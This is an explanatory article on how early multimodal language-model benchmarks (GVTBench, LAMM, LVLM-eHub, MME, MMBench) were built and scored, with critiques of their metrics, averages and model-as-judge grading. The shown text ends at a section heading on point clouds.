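# Early benchmarks for multimodal large language models: how GVTBench, LAMM, LVLM-eHub, MME and MMBench test models, and what their scores show

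## The models, the older tests, and the choices a benchmark must make

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model joined to an encoder for images or other inputs. Given a photograph and the question "How many dogs are there?", it replies in text. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions and a procedure for scoring the replies.

Five benchmarks for these models appeared between May and July 2023. *What Makes for Good Visual Tokenizers for Large Language Models?*, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2023), introduced GVTBench in May to compare image encoders. Three more benchmarks followed in June. *LAMM*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues (2023), also covers point clouds (3D scenes stored as sets of points in space). *LVLM-eHub*, by Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023), combines 47 existing datasets with a public vote. *MME*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), is a set of yes-or-no questions.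 All three June teams described their benchmark as a first. *MMBench*, by Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), followed in July with multiple-choice questions. Some of these papers use LVLM or VLM instead of MLLM for the same kind of model.

### How the models worked

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review by members of the MME, MMBench and LLaVA teams, describes the usual model design as three modules: an encoder, a connector and a language model.

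The image encoder cuts a picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The model that Yin and colleagues trained for LAMM cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 squares. Few builders trained the encoder from scratch. According to Wang and colleagues, builders commonly took it from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text.

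A language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works with word embeddings, the vectors into which it converts text. The connector translates the image vectors into this form. It may be a single layer of weights that maps each image vector to one the size of a word embedding, or a small network that also condenses the image into fewer vectors. Connectors vary a good deal in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, where LLaVA passes 256 vectors per image to its language model and BLIP-2 passes 32.

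The language model receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence, and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p(w_o \mid w_V, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, w_V, w_T)$$

Here $w_V$ stands for the image vectors, $w_T$ for the question, $w_o$ for a reply of $L$ tokens, and $w_{<t}$ for the tokens before token $t$. The model gives each next token a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole reply. A benchmark can let the model write a reply and then grade the text. It can also use likelihood scoring, which computes the probability of each candidate answer without having the model write a reply, and takes the one with the highest probability as the model's choice.

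Training usually began with the model learning to reproduce the captions of a large number of images, which taught it to match pictures with words. The next stage, instruction tuning, trained the model further on examples of instructions and good replies. This lets a model attempt a task described only in the user's instructions, and so improves its zero-shot performance, meaning its performance on a task without training on that task's data.

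Instruction tuning also seems to have made the models wordier. Xu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate household plans written by eight models from 1 to 5. BLIP-2, which had no instruction tuning, scored highest for conciseness, at 3.25, compared with 1.86 for LLaVA and 1.48 for mPLUG-Owl. The raters also found BLIP-2's plans the least reasonable of the eight.

Five models recur in the results of 2023:

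- BLIP-2 (January 2023) joins a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, one whose weights stay fixed, through a small trainable network called a Q-Former.
- InstructBLIP (May 2023) keeps that design and adds instruction tuning on 13 question-answering datasets.
- LLaVA (April 2023) links an image encoder from CLIP to Vicuna, an open chatbot model, through one layer of weights, and learned from 158,000 instruction examples that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions without seeing the images.
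- MiniGPT-4 (April 2023) takes its image encoder from BLIP-2 and its language model from Vicuna, and its builders trained only the layer between them, 3.1 million parameters out of 7 billion.
- mPLUG-Owl (April 2023) learned first from about 204 million image-text pairs, after which its builders tuned its language model, LLaMA, on LLaVA's instruction examples.

The models were trained on very different amounts of instruction data, which matters for almost every ranking of them. MiniGPT-4 had about 3,500 examples. For InstructBLIP, Xu and colleagues give 16 million in their table and 1.6 million in their text, but even the lower figure is ten times what LLaVA had.

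### Why the older tests fitted badly

Researchers already had tests for systems that combine images and language. VQAv2 consists of questions about images, mostly with answers of one or two words. In COCO Caption, a system describes a photograph, and a program compares the wording with captions that people wrote. Both tests suited systems trained to produce exactly those kinds of output.

*SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) says that VQAv2 counts an answer only if it matches the key exactly. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that gets no credit for correctly answering "bicycle" because the key has "bike". A model that replies in full sentences does worse, since even "The man is riding a bike" does not match "bike". Wang and colleagues judged exact matching infeasible for MLLMs and relaxed it, so that a reply passes if its first sentence contains the answer in the key.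 Under this rule the full sentence passes, but "bicycle" still fails, and "There is no bike in the picture" would pass.

Caption metrics have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. BLEU and CIDEr both reward a caption for sharing words and short phrases with human captions. Xu and colleagues show a photograph for which a model wrote "The image features a close-up view of a small, sparkling tiara." Five people had also described a tiara or crown, but in different words ("A tiara is sitting on a grey surface", for instance), and the model's caption got a CIDEr score of 0.001. When Xu's team asked GPT-3.5 to compare the captions, it gave the model's 7 to 9 points and the human ones 5 or 6. GPT-3.5 could not see the photograph, so its scores are weak evidence that the model's caption was better, but weak evidence is enough to show that a score near zero was wrong.

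A single score for a whole dataset also hides which skills a model is weak in. Liu and colleagues object that the older datasets reveal little about particular skills, so they are little help to anyone trying to improve a model. Wang and colleagues object more narrowly that most of the questions about numbers in VQAv2 also require an understanding of the scene, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with counting. The gaps between skills can be large. On MME, InstructBLIP correctly answered 95% of the questions about whether an object was present and 53% of those about where it was, when guessing would get 50%.

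Xu and colleagues list COCO among the training data of both BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl, and GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction examples about COCO images. A good score on COCO captions may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the collection and its caption style. Training on the test items themselves would be more serious. Fu and colleagues argue in *MME* that nobody can rule this out when every team assembles its own training data. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any model was trained on test items.

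Several developers had avoided these problems by rarely using such tests. According to Yin and colleagues, the developers of LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl offered only demonstrations and user studies. A demonstration shows that a model can do something at least once, on an example its developers chose, but not how often it fails.

The mPLUG-Owl team wrote OwlEval, a set of 82 open-ended questions about 50 images, and had people judge the replies. Human judges can recognize that "bicycle" and "bike" mean the same thing. But Liu and colleagues point out that different judges may reach different results, and that hiring judges after every experiment is expensive. The set is also very small. If each question were scored as right or wrong, a model that got half of the 82 right would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, too wide to separate most of the models that researchers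 wanted to compare. With 3,000 questions, the margin would fall below 2 points.

### What a protocol has to settle

An evaluation protocol is the full set of choices that determine how a model is scored. Two teams can test the same ability on the same photographs and still rank models differently if they differ on one of these choices.

The first choice is where to get the questions. Existing datasets are large, take little effort to reuse, and allow comparison with specialised systems already trained for the same task, but they may overlap with the models' training data. For this reason, Fu and colleagues wrote all of MME's questions by hand, although many of the images still come from public collections. Generating new questions from old labels takes less work than writing them by hand. Wang and colleagues did this by inserting object names into a fixed sentence ("Does {obj} exist in the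 image?").

A model that guesses can expect half the marks on balanced yes-or-no questions, a quarter on questions with four options, and almost none on free-text questions. The answer format also affects how much the score depends on following instructions. Every MME question ends with the words "Please answer yes or no". The MME team had tried multiple choice and concluded that models of the time might not be able to follow such instructions. The MMBench team had the same problem, with many models writing a sentence instead of a letter, but they kept multiple choice and used ChatGPT to work out which option each sentence meant.

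The 2024 survey by Fu and colleagues distinguishes between marking by scripts, by people and by language models. A script gives the same result every time but can miss a correct answer in unexpected words. People can understand such answers but cost more. A language model is cheap and can handle paraphrases, but Xu and colleagues warn that GPT grades replies about images without seeing the images, and that its grades are sometimes inaccurate.

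Aggregation, the rule for combining scores, gets less attention than it should. MME's perception score is a sum over ten subtasks of equal weight, so 20 images of printed text count for as much as 200 images of landmarks. GVTBench's average mixes accuracy percentages with CIDEr, which is not a percentage and can exceed 100. The best specialised system in the LVLM-eHub tables scores 124.77 on one captioning dataset.

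The last choice is whether to publish the answer key. If the key is public, anyone can run the test, but anyone can also train a model on it, deliberately or by accident. Liu and colleagues published the answers to 40% of MMBench and withheld the other 60%. To test a model on the withheld part, researchers must send its replies to a server. The questions and images in that part are still public, so only the answers are hidden.

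The table sets out what the five teams chose, in order of appearance.

| Benchmark | Institutions | Tasks | Size | Source of questions | Answer format | Marker | Headline score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GVTBench (May 2023) | National University of Singapore; Tencent | Question answering, captioning, object counting, object identification | 40,000 questions in the two new object tasks; 440,000 listed for VQAv2 and 25,000 for COCO captions | Existing datasets; new questions from existing object labels | Free text, a number, or yes/no | Script | Average of accuracies and CIDEr |
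| LAMM (June 2023) | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beihang, Sydney, Fudan and Dalian universities | 9 image tasks, 3 point-cloud tasks | 62,439 image samples; 12,788 point-cloud samples | Existing datasets | Free text | Script; GPT for one metric | None; separate metrics for each task |
| LVLM-eHub (June 2023) | Shanghai AI Laboratory; University of Hong Kong; Peking University | 6 categories of ability, plus open conversation | 47 datasets; 1,425 votes by 13 June 2023 | Existing datasets; users' own questions | Free text, yes/no, or a choice by likelihood | Scripts, language models and people | Average per category, relative to the best model; Elo rating from votes |
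| MME (June 2023) | Tencent Youtu Lab; Xiamen University | 10 perception and 4 cognition subtasks | 1,187 images; 2,374 questions | Written by hand | Yes/no | Script | Points out of 2,000 (perception) and 800 (cognition) |
| MMBench (July 2023) | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Nanyang Technological University; Chinese University of Hong Kong; National University of Singapore; Zhejiang University | 20 abilities | 2,974 questions; 3,217 in version 1.1 | New questions and existing datasets | One of 2 to 4 options | ChatGPT matches the reply to an option | Share of questions answered correctly under every rotation of the options |

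The benchmarks' sizes are hard to compare because the teams counted different things. One LAMM sample may require the model to find every object in a photograph, while an MME question requires only a one-word answer. Xu and colleagues count datasets and don't give a total number of questions.

Other researchers have misreported MME's size. *MME* lists 30 images each for existence, count, position and colour; 147 for film posters and 170 for celebrities; 200 each for scenes, landmarks and artworks; 20 for printed text; 70 for commonsense reasoning; and 20 each for calculation, translation and code. That makes 1,187 images and, at two questions per image, 2,374 questions. Li and colleagues, whose SEED-Bench is a larger successor to these benchmarks, give 2,194 questions in their table and 2,914 in their text. They also call their own set of 19,242 questions nine times the size of MME, which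 fits only the lower figure, so 2,914 looks like 2,194 with two digits swapped. *SEED-Bench-2* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2023) repeats 2,194.

Both numbers for MMBench in the table are correct, but they apply to different dates. Liu and colleagues began with 2,974 questions and had 3,217 in version 1.1 (April 2024), so an MMBench score from 2023 and one from a later paper may not be based on the same questions.

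## Counting and identifying objects: GVTBench

Wang and colleagues built GVTBench to find out which image encoder works best inside an MLLM. CLIP was the usual choice in early 2023, but they knew of no study that had compared it with the alternatives. Scores of finished models could not show which encoder was best, because such models usually also differ in language model, connector and training data. The team therefore changed only the encoder, and trained and tested each version in the same way. They also used the benchmark to rank their own model, GVT, against other teams' models, but it is much less convincing for that purpose.

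### The four tasks

GVTBench takes its visual question answering (VQA) and captioning tasks from existing datasets. For the other two tasks, Object Counting and Multi-Class Identification, its team generated questions from the object labels in two image collections, COCO and VCR (a dataset of film scenes).

| Task | Images | Prompt | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA | VQAv2 | The dataset's own question | Accuracy |
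| Captioning | COCO | "Describe this image in a sentence: This is an image of" | CIDEr; also SPICE, another caption metric |
| Object Counting | COCO and VCR, 10,000 questions each | "Question: How many {obj} are there in the image? Answer:" | Accuracy |
| Multi-Class Identification | COCO and VCR, 10,000 questions each | "Question: Does {obj} exist in the image? Answer:" | Accuracy |

Wang and colleagues treat VQA and captioning as tests of semantic understanding, and the two object tasks as tests of fine-grained perception. They made new counting questions because VQAv2's number questions often test both kinds of ability. To answer "How many people are waiting for the bus?", for example, a model must work out who is waiting before it can count them. The new questions leave out that step, although a model must still recognize the objects it counts.

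GVTBench's counting questions cover only the most numerous kinds of object in each image, up to three. Most kinds appear only once in a photograph, so counting randomly chosen objects would be too easy. A script takes the number from the first sentence of the model's reply, and only the exact number is marked correct.

For identification, GVTBench asks yes-or-no questions about up to three objects that are in the image and an equal number that are not. It uses this format because a model asked to list objects may use more specific names than the dataset's labels, which makes marking unreliable. Each question counts separately, so a model that always says yes should get 50%. MME's paired questions address this weakness.

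### Five encoders in one model

The five encoders share an architecture (ViT-B) but were trained differently. DeiT learned to predict the category labels people had given to images. CLIP learned from images paired with captions. The other three are self-supervised, meaning they learned from images alone. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of a picture, while DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned largely by matching different views of the same picture.

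Wang and colleagues linked each encoder to the language model Vicuna through the same type of connector. They trained each combination twice on about 5 million image-text pairs, once with the encoder frozen and once tuning it along with the connector. Vicuna stayed frozen both times. Each cell below gives the score with the encoder frozen, then the score with it tuned. The last column is recalculated from their scores, leaving out CIDEr.

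| Encoder | Pretraining images | VQA | CIDEr | Counting | Identification | Published average | Mean of the three accuracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT | 1.28 million | 48.3 / 50.7 | 65.8 / 38.4 | 37.5 / 41.0 | 83.6 / 86.9 | 58.8 / 54.3 | 56.5 / 59.5 |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 50.1 / 47.3 | 45.0 / 54.1 | 46.5 / 44.5 | 80.8 / 86.6 | 55.6 / 58.1 | 59.1 / 59.5 |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 48.4 / 48.9 | 37.3 / 48.0 | 47.5 / 47.5 | 82.7 / 88.7 | 53.4 / 58.2 | 59.5 / 61.7 |
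| DINOv2 | 142 million | 51.3 / 50.5 | 67.9 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 43.5 | 86.0 / 84.1 | 63.1 / 56.9 | 61.4 / 59.4 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 52.2 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 64.2 | 42.5 / 45.5 | 86.0 / 88.0 | 62.5 / 61.4 | 60.2 / 60.4 |

Among the frozen encoders, CLIP was best at VQA and captioning, with DINOv2 close behind, and MAE was best at counting. Wang and colleagues concluded that self-supervised encoders are better at fine-grained perception, but the scores support this only for counting with frozen encoders, where the self-supervised DINO, DINOv2 and MAE all beat CLIP and DeiT. In identification, frozen CLIP tied with DINOv2, and DeiT beat DINO and MAE. After tuning, CLIP counted better than DINO and DINOv2.

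Even the counting result may be less reliable than it looks. All ten counting scores in the table are whole or half percentages, which would be very unlikely for scores on 10,000 questions rounded to one decimal place. The team may have rounded more coarsely or used a smaller sample for this experiment. With 200 questions, for instance, each score would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and MAE's 5-point lead over CLIP could be due to chance.

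The team also advised developers to keep the encoder frozen. Tuning lowered CLIP's VQA accuracy by 4.5 points and DINOv2's CIDEr by 18.3. They conjecture that 5 million examples are too few to preserve what an encoder learned from a much larger collection. DINO and MAE, which had learned from less data, produced better captions after tuning. DeiT fits the conjecture less well, because its CIDEr fell by 27.4 even though it had also learned from only 1.28 million images.

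### What CIDEr does to the average

The published average is the plain mean of four numbers, one of which is CIDEr. For DINOv2, frozen and then tuned, it works out as follows:

$$\frac{51.3 + 67.9 + 47.0 + 86.0}{4} \approx 63.1 \qquad \frac{50.5 + 49.6 + 43.5 + 84.1}{4} \approx 56.9$$

A quarter of the 18.3-point fall in CIDEr is 4.6, so captioning alone accounts for about 4.6 of the 6.2 points that DINOv2 lost.

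The average weights the four scores equally, but the ranking of the frozen encoders depends far more on captioning than on question answering, because their CIDEr scores range over 32 points and their VQA accuracies over only 4. Without CIDEr, MAE moves from last place to third, and DeiT drops from third to last. The case for freezing also weakens, because tuning CLIP lowers its published average by about a point but barely changes its mean accuracy, and tuned MAE has the highest mean accuracy of all ten combinations.

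This matters more because CIDEr is sensitive to wording. When Xu and colleagues changed only the prompt for one model, VPGTrans, on another captioning dataset, its CIDEr score rose from 19.66 to 48.13. A change of that size would move a four-part average by 7 points, about the gap between frozen CLIP and frozen DINO.

Two of the published averages are also wrong, though correcting them doesn't change the rankings. Frozen MAE's four scores average 54.0, not 53.4, and LLaVA's six scores in the comparison of whole models average 42.2, not 44.7.

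### GVT against other models

Wang and colleagues wanted an encoder that kept CLIP's strength in captioning and VQA but counted better. They trained a new encoder to reproduce the vectors that CLIP produces for each small square of an image. In the ViT-B experiment, the new encoder reached 46.5% accuracy in counting, compared with 42.5% for frozen CLIP, and averaged 63.7 compared with 62.5, but its VQA accuracy was 2.8 points lower. GVT uses a larger encoder trained the same way, with Vicuna as its language model.

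The next table compares GVT with three other models. For the object tasks, the second number in a cell is the score Xu and colleagues got when they ran these tasks for LVLM-eHub, their wider suite. They did not test GVT.

| Task | GVT | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA | 60.4 | 62.4 | 58.2 | 39.0 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 89.9 | 93.3 | 80.6 | 48.3 |
| COCO counting | 56.2 | 48.0 / 48.90 | 21.5 / 20.86 | 22.2 / 20.56 |
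| VCR counting | 40.3 | 20.2 / 25.05 | 25.1 / 25.26 | 24.6 / 24.60 |
| COCO identification | 89.3 | 81.9 / 86.06 | 76.8 / 72.70 | 52.0 / 49.66 |
| VCR identification | 78.9 | 68.9 / 66.59 | 70.1 / 66.02 | 66.9 / 66.90 |
| Average (first scores only) | 69.2 | 62.5 | 55.4 | 42.2 |

BLIP-2 is ahead on VQA and captions, so GVT's lead comes entirely from the object tasks. Those tasks account for four of the six scores here, compared with two of four in the encoder comparison. Weighting the four tasks equally, instead of the six scores, would cut GVT's lead from 6.7 points to 4.4.

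GVT was also trained on these tasks, with questions generated from two object-detection datasets, Objects365 and OpenImages. One training prompt was "Does {obj} exist in the image?", which is the test question word for word. Another was "How many {obj}s are there in the image?", with answers from 1 to 9. The training images came from different collections than the test images, so this is not data leakage, but it makes the comparison with models that lacked such training unfair. GVT's lead over those models therefore cannot be attributed to its encoder alone. The comparison between encoders is not affected, because this training was the same for every encoder.

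Wang and colleagues broke down the counting results by correct answer and found that GVT's advantage was confined to small numbers. On COCO questions with an answer from 1 to 3, GVT was right 74.7% of the time and BLIP-2 61.1%. For answers from 4 to 6, GVT got 4.7%, the lowest of the four models, while BLIP-2 got 12.1% and the other two each got 11.0%. From 7 to 9, none of them reached 2%. GVT still led by a wide margin overall because, judging from its scores, about three quarters of the questions have an answer from 1 to 3. On VCR, GVT got 40% of the counts right and MiniGPT-4 25%, but their average errors were nearly the same, at 1.49 and 1.51 objects.

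### The same tasks in a second laboratory

Xu and colleagues used 10,000 questions for each object task and prompts that were the same except for punctuation. The two laboratories' scores differ by an average of 2.1 points across the twelve pairs in the table. The largest difference, just under 5 points, is for BLIP-2 on VCR counting. With so many questions, several differences are too large for sampling error to explain, and may reflect different model versions or text-generation settings.

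In both laboratories, BLIP-2 beat the other two shared models by a large margin on both COCO tasks. On VCR identification, where the gaps were smaller, the order of the three models reversed, although less than a point separated them in the second laboratory. A lead of 20 points on these tasks is therefore dependable, but a lead of 3 or 4 may disappear when somebody else runs the test.

Laboratories can agree on a model's score even if the model ignores the image. LLaVA's scores on COCO identification are about what it would get by always answering yes, and Xu and colleagues found that it did always answer yes on POPE, another yes-or-no test of whether objects are present. Always answering yes would explain its 66.9% on VCR only if about two thirds of the correct answers there were yes. But Otter, which answered yes to at least 85% of the POPE questions, scored only 51.6% on VCR, which fits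 an even split better.

### What a narrow test leaves out and what it does well

In *SEED-Bench*, Li and colleagues criticize GVTBench for covering only "limited aspects of visual understanding". Three of them also worked on GVTBench. Neither of GVTBench's new tasks requires a model to read text, say where an object is or interpret what people are doing. SEED-Bench tests all of these with multiple-choice questions. GVT came tenth of 18 models on it with 33.5%, while BLIP-2 came third with 46.4%. GVT's 27-point lead over LLaVA disappeared, and the two models scored almost the same. GVT was not built for the video questions in SEED-Bench, but it also trailed BLIP-2 on the image questions, by 14 points.

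For its original purpose, though, GVTBench has an advantage over broad suites that test finished models. When only the encoder changes, a difference in scores can be traced to the encoder. The object tasks are also large, and 10,000 questions give a margin of error of about 1 point. MME has only 60 questions about counting, so a single answer moves that score by 1.7 points. Because every GVTBench question has the same form, the team could also break down the errors by the size of the correct answer, and found that GVT had trouble with numbers above 3.

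### Later comparisons of encoders

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had used ready-made encoders trained on different data. CLIP had learned from about 300 times as many images as DINO, so its better results might come from training on captions or from the amount of data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by training CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images. They put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. The two models scored within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. The CLIP model was clearly ahead only on reading text in images, where it scored 47.5% to the DINO model's 40.0%.

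This suggests that much of CLIP's advantage over DINO in VQA came from its larger training set. The evidence is weaker for captioning, where the gap on GVTBench was widest, because the 2025 tests had no captioning task. Labels may help with captioning, since on GVTBench frozen DeiT, which was trained with labels, scored 20.8 CIDEr points higher than frozen DINO, which learned from the same number of images without them.

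In October 2026, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger comparison. It tested 70 frozen encoders with each of three small language models, 210 combinations in all, on 11 benchmarks. Encoders trained with captions took the top places, while MAE encoders trained on web images were near the bottom. On GVTBench, MAE also had the lowest average of the frozen encoders, but DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, beat the caption-trained CLIP by 63.1 to 62.5. The 2026 average has the same flaw as GVTBench's, since two of its 11 parts are CIDEr scores, which can vary more than accuracies. CIDEr scores on COCO range from 1.5 to 85.9, while VQAv2 accuracies range from 34.2 to 68.1.

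Yang and colleagues did not test counting, so MAE's best result on GVTBench remains unchecked. They did include POPE, which resembles the identification task, and which encoder scored higher depended on the language model. With Qwen2.5, the large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP scored almost the same, at 89.9 and 89.2. CLIP led by 11 points with Qwen3, and DINOv2 led by 11 with SmolLM2. Wang and colleagues tested their encoders only with Vicuna, so their finding that self-supervised encoders perceive objects better may not hold for other language models.

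## Computer-vision tasks, point clouds and a model as judge: LAMM

GVTBench added two tasks about objects to question answering and captioning, while LAMM's benchmark covers a much wider range of computer-vision tasks. These include drawing boxes around objects, marking the joints of a human body, reading street signs and finding furniture in scans of rooms. Researchers designed most of these tasks for specialised systems that output labels or coordinates. An MLLM outputs only text, so much of the benchmark consists of rules for converting that text into a form that the tasks' original metrics can score.

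LAMM is also the name of an instruction-tuning dataset, a training framework and a model, which Yin and colleagues tested alongside LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl. They posted the paper on 11 June 2023 and revised it that November.

### Twelve tasks from existing datasets

The nine image tasks use 11 datasets, counting the two questions about CelebA faces separately. The three point-cloud tasks all use scans of indoor scenes.

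| Task | Dataset | What the model must do | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | CIFAR-10 | Name the object in a tiny picture (ten classes) | Accuracy |
| Fine-grained classification | UCMerced | Name the type of land in an aerial photograph | Accuracy |
| Object detection | VOC2012 | Name the objects and give a box for each | mAP |
| Question answering | ScienceQA, AI2D | Choose an answer about a picture or diagram | Accuracy |
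| Captioning | Flickr30k | Describe a photograph | BLEU |
| Counting | FSC147 | Count objects, often dozens of them | Mean absolute error |
| Text recognition | SVT | Read words in street photographs | Word accuracy |
| Face attributes | CelebA (smile; hair) | Say whether a person is smiling; give the hair colour | Accuracy |
| Keypoint detection | LSP | Give the positions of a person's joints | Share of joints placed closely enough |
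| 3D detection | ScanNet | Give 3D boxes for the objects in a room | mAP |
| 3D grounding | ScanRefer | Find the object that a sentence describes | mAP |
| 3D question answering | ScanQA | Choose one of six answers about a room | Accuracy |

Yin and colleagues supplemented these traditional task metrics with a binary locating metric, which tests only whether the model points to the right place, and a GPT metric, in which a language model grades the replies. They did not combine the results into one score, so LAMM avoids GVTBench's problem of averaging accuracies with CIDEr.

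### From a reply to a mark

Each prompt defines the task and states the output format. The model reasons first and then answers. A script extracts the answer using NLTK, a programming library that can pick out the nouns in a sentence, and regular expressions, which are search patterns for text such as option letters or coordinates. LAMM then applies the task's metric to the extracted text.

For classification, the script also accepts synonyms of the correct label, so "bike" can match "bicycle", but extraction can still go wrong in other ways. For example, a search for matching nouns would find two of CIFAR-10's class names in the reply "The ears could belong to a cat, but this is a dog". Asking for reasoning first makes such replies more likely, because the model may mention answers it goes on to reject. In *SEED-Bench*, Li and colleagues argue that LAMM's reliance on entity extraction and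 a GPT metric can make its results less accurate and reliable.

The prompts also matter, and the paper omits the one for the face tasks. The appendix repeats the prompt for reading text in its place, so nobody can rerun the face tasks from the paper alone.

LAMM reports "Failed", rather than a score of zero, when its script could not turn a model's replies into a score. All four models got this result on keypoint detection. A model may fail because it cannot see where the elbow is, or because it describes the elbow's position in words when the script needs coordinates.

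Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on LAMM, later tested how much the answer format had affected the scores. Their evaluation framework, *ChEF*, which appeared in November, replaced free text with likelihood scoring. The table compares results for the four models.

| Test | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl | LAMM | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, free text (LAMM) | 60.83 | 46.22 | 42.5 | 37.9 | 10 |
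| CIFAR-10 accuracy, likelihood (ChEF) | 89.40 | 80.80 | 79.67 | 80.70 | 10 |
| VOC2012 mAP, free text (LAMM) | 1.42 | 0.92 | 0.158 | 7.20 | – |
| VOC2012 accuracy, choice of boxes by likelihood (ChEF) | 26.01 | 26.51 | 28.50 | 29.58 | 25 |

When likelihood scoring replaced free text, the LAMM model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than doubled, and it drew level with MiniGPT-4, which had led by 8 points. Some of the gain comes from the easier task, since a model that chooses among ten classes cannot give an answer outside them. The models may also have been different versions. Even so, a score of 37.9 is clearly a poor measure of how well the LAMM model recognizes a frog or a truck. Shi and colleagues also found that free-text scores varied widely with the wording of the question, while likelihood scores varied much less.

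Likelihood scoring did not help with every task. LAMM lists MiniGPT-4 as "Failed" in counting, and ChEF gives it 22.52%, when random choice would get 20%. LLaVA's average counting error on LAMM was 56.2 objects. FSC147's images contain 56 objects on average, so answering "zero" every time would have produced about the same error.

### Boxes and points

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard metric for object detection. It counts a predicted box as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one sufficiently. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

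$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cap B_{\text{true}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{pred}} \cup B_{\text{true}})}$$

On VOC2012, the usual threshold is 0.5. For each class, a program sorts the predicted boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. At each step it calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$, and mAP is its mean over all $C$ classes:

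$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\int_0^1 p_c(r)\,dr$$

This suits a specialised detector, which attaches a confidence to every box. An MLLM that writes its boxes as text normally gives no confidences, so the program has no good way to sort them. Missed objects, extra boxes and loosely fitting boxes also lower the score.

The binary locating metric is much more lenient, since it needs only a point inside the true box. Yin and colleagues give the example of a bird, which a model can locate correctly while drawing a poor box around it. Suppose the bird's true box is 40 pixels square, and the model's box starts at the same corner but is 70 pixels square. The boxes share 1,600 square pixels and together cover 4,900, so the IoU is 0.33 and the box fails. The middle of the model's box is 35 pixels from the corner in each direction, which is inside the true box, so the point passes.

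The LAMM model scored 31.2 on the locating metric and 7.20 mAP on VOC2012. (The paper's text gives the mAP as 4.8%, perhaps left over from an earlier version.) The higher locating score suggests that the model could often find roughly where an object was but could not write down an accurate box. However, 31.2 is hard to judge without knowing what guessing would score. If an object's box covers 30% of a photograph, a random point has a 30% chance of landing in it, and always pointing to the middle may do better, because people tend to put their subject there.

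Training data also explains the LAMM model's lead in detection more simply than better visual perception does. Its instruction data included conversations made from object-detection labels, so it had been trained to write boxes as text. GVT had the same kind of advantage on GVTBench's object tasks. In ChEF's version of the detection task, models don't have to write coordinates. They first identify the object, then choose among several boxes made by shifting and resizing the true one. The LAMM model still came first of the four, but its score of 29.58% was less than 5 points above random choice. Shikra and Kosmos-2, which were trained specifically to locate objects, scored about 55%.

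Much stronger models still had trouble writing coordinates. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found in early trials that many models failed when asked for bounding boxes directly, so they split detection into questions the models could answer well. A program divides the picture into a grid and prompts the model to say whether each cell contains any part of the object. It discards the empty cells and repeats this on the rest until only the object remains.

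This method has limits, so Ramachandran and colleagues also applied it to a specialised detector. The comparison separates losses caused by a model's poor vision from those caused by the method, which LAMM's mAP cannot do. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still trailed the specialists on every task. They came closest on tasks about what things are and did worse on tasks about geometry, a pattern that would also fit the LAMM model's results.

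### A judge that cannot see the picture

For the GPT metric, GPT compares each model's reply with a reference answer and assesses the reply's relevance and accuracy. LLaVA scored 50.16, the LAMM model 48.44, mPLUG-Owl 41.88 and MiniGPT-4 7.28.

The paper is unclear about what these numbers measure. The main text describes them as scores for the replies, but the appendix describes ranking the models against each other. If the numbers come from rankings, MiniGPT-4's 7.28 means that GPT usually ranked the other models' replies higher, which could happen even if MiniGPT-4's were only slightly worse. Adding or removing a model could then change the other models' scores.

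LLaVA scored best on both BLEU and the GPT metric, but the two metrics ranked the other three models in opposite orders. MiniGPT-4 was second on BLEU and last on the GPT metric, and the LAMM model was the reverse. All four BLEU scores were below 7 out of 100, so none of the models wrote captions that looked much like the human ones. These low scores are poor evidence that the captions were wrong, for the same reason that CIDEr's near-zero score for the tiara was.

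GPT can recognize a paraphrase, which BLEU cannot, but it isn't given the image. Suppose the reference is "A man rides a horse along a beach", and a model adds that a dog is running behind them. A judge with only the reference cannot tell whether the dog is there. If it penalises everything the reference doesn't mention, it will mark down correct details that the human annotator left out. If it accepts plausible additions, it will reward invented ones, which a model can easily produce once it has learned what beaches usually contain. The judge will also repeat any mistake in the reference.

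The two metrics therefore fail in different ways, and their disagreement doesn't show which is more accurate. People would have to look at the images and grade a sample of the replies to find out. Shi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in ChEF to grade the quality of models' language, acknowledged that the effectiveness of GPT as an evaluator "has not been conclusively determined".

### Point clouds and a score of 99.89

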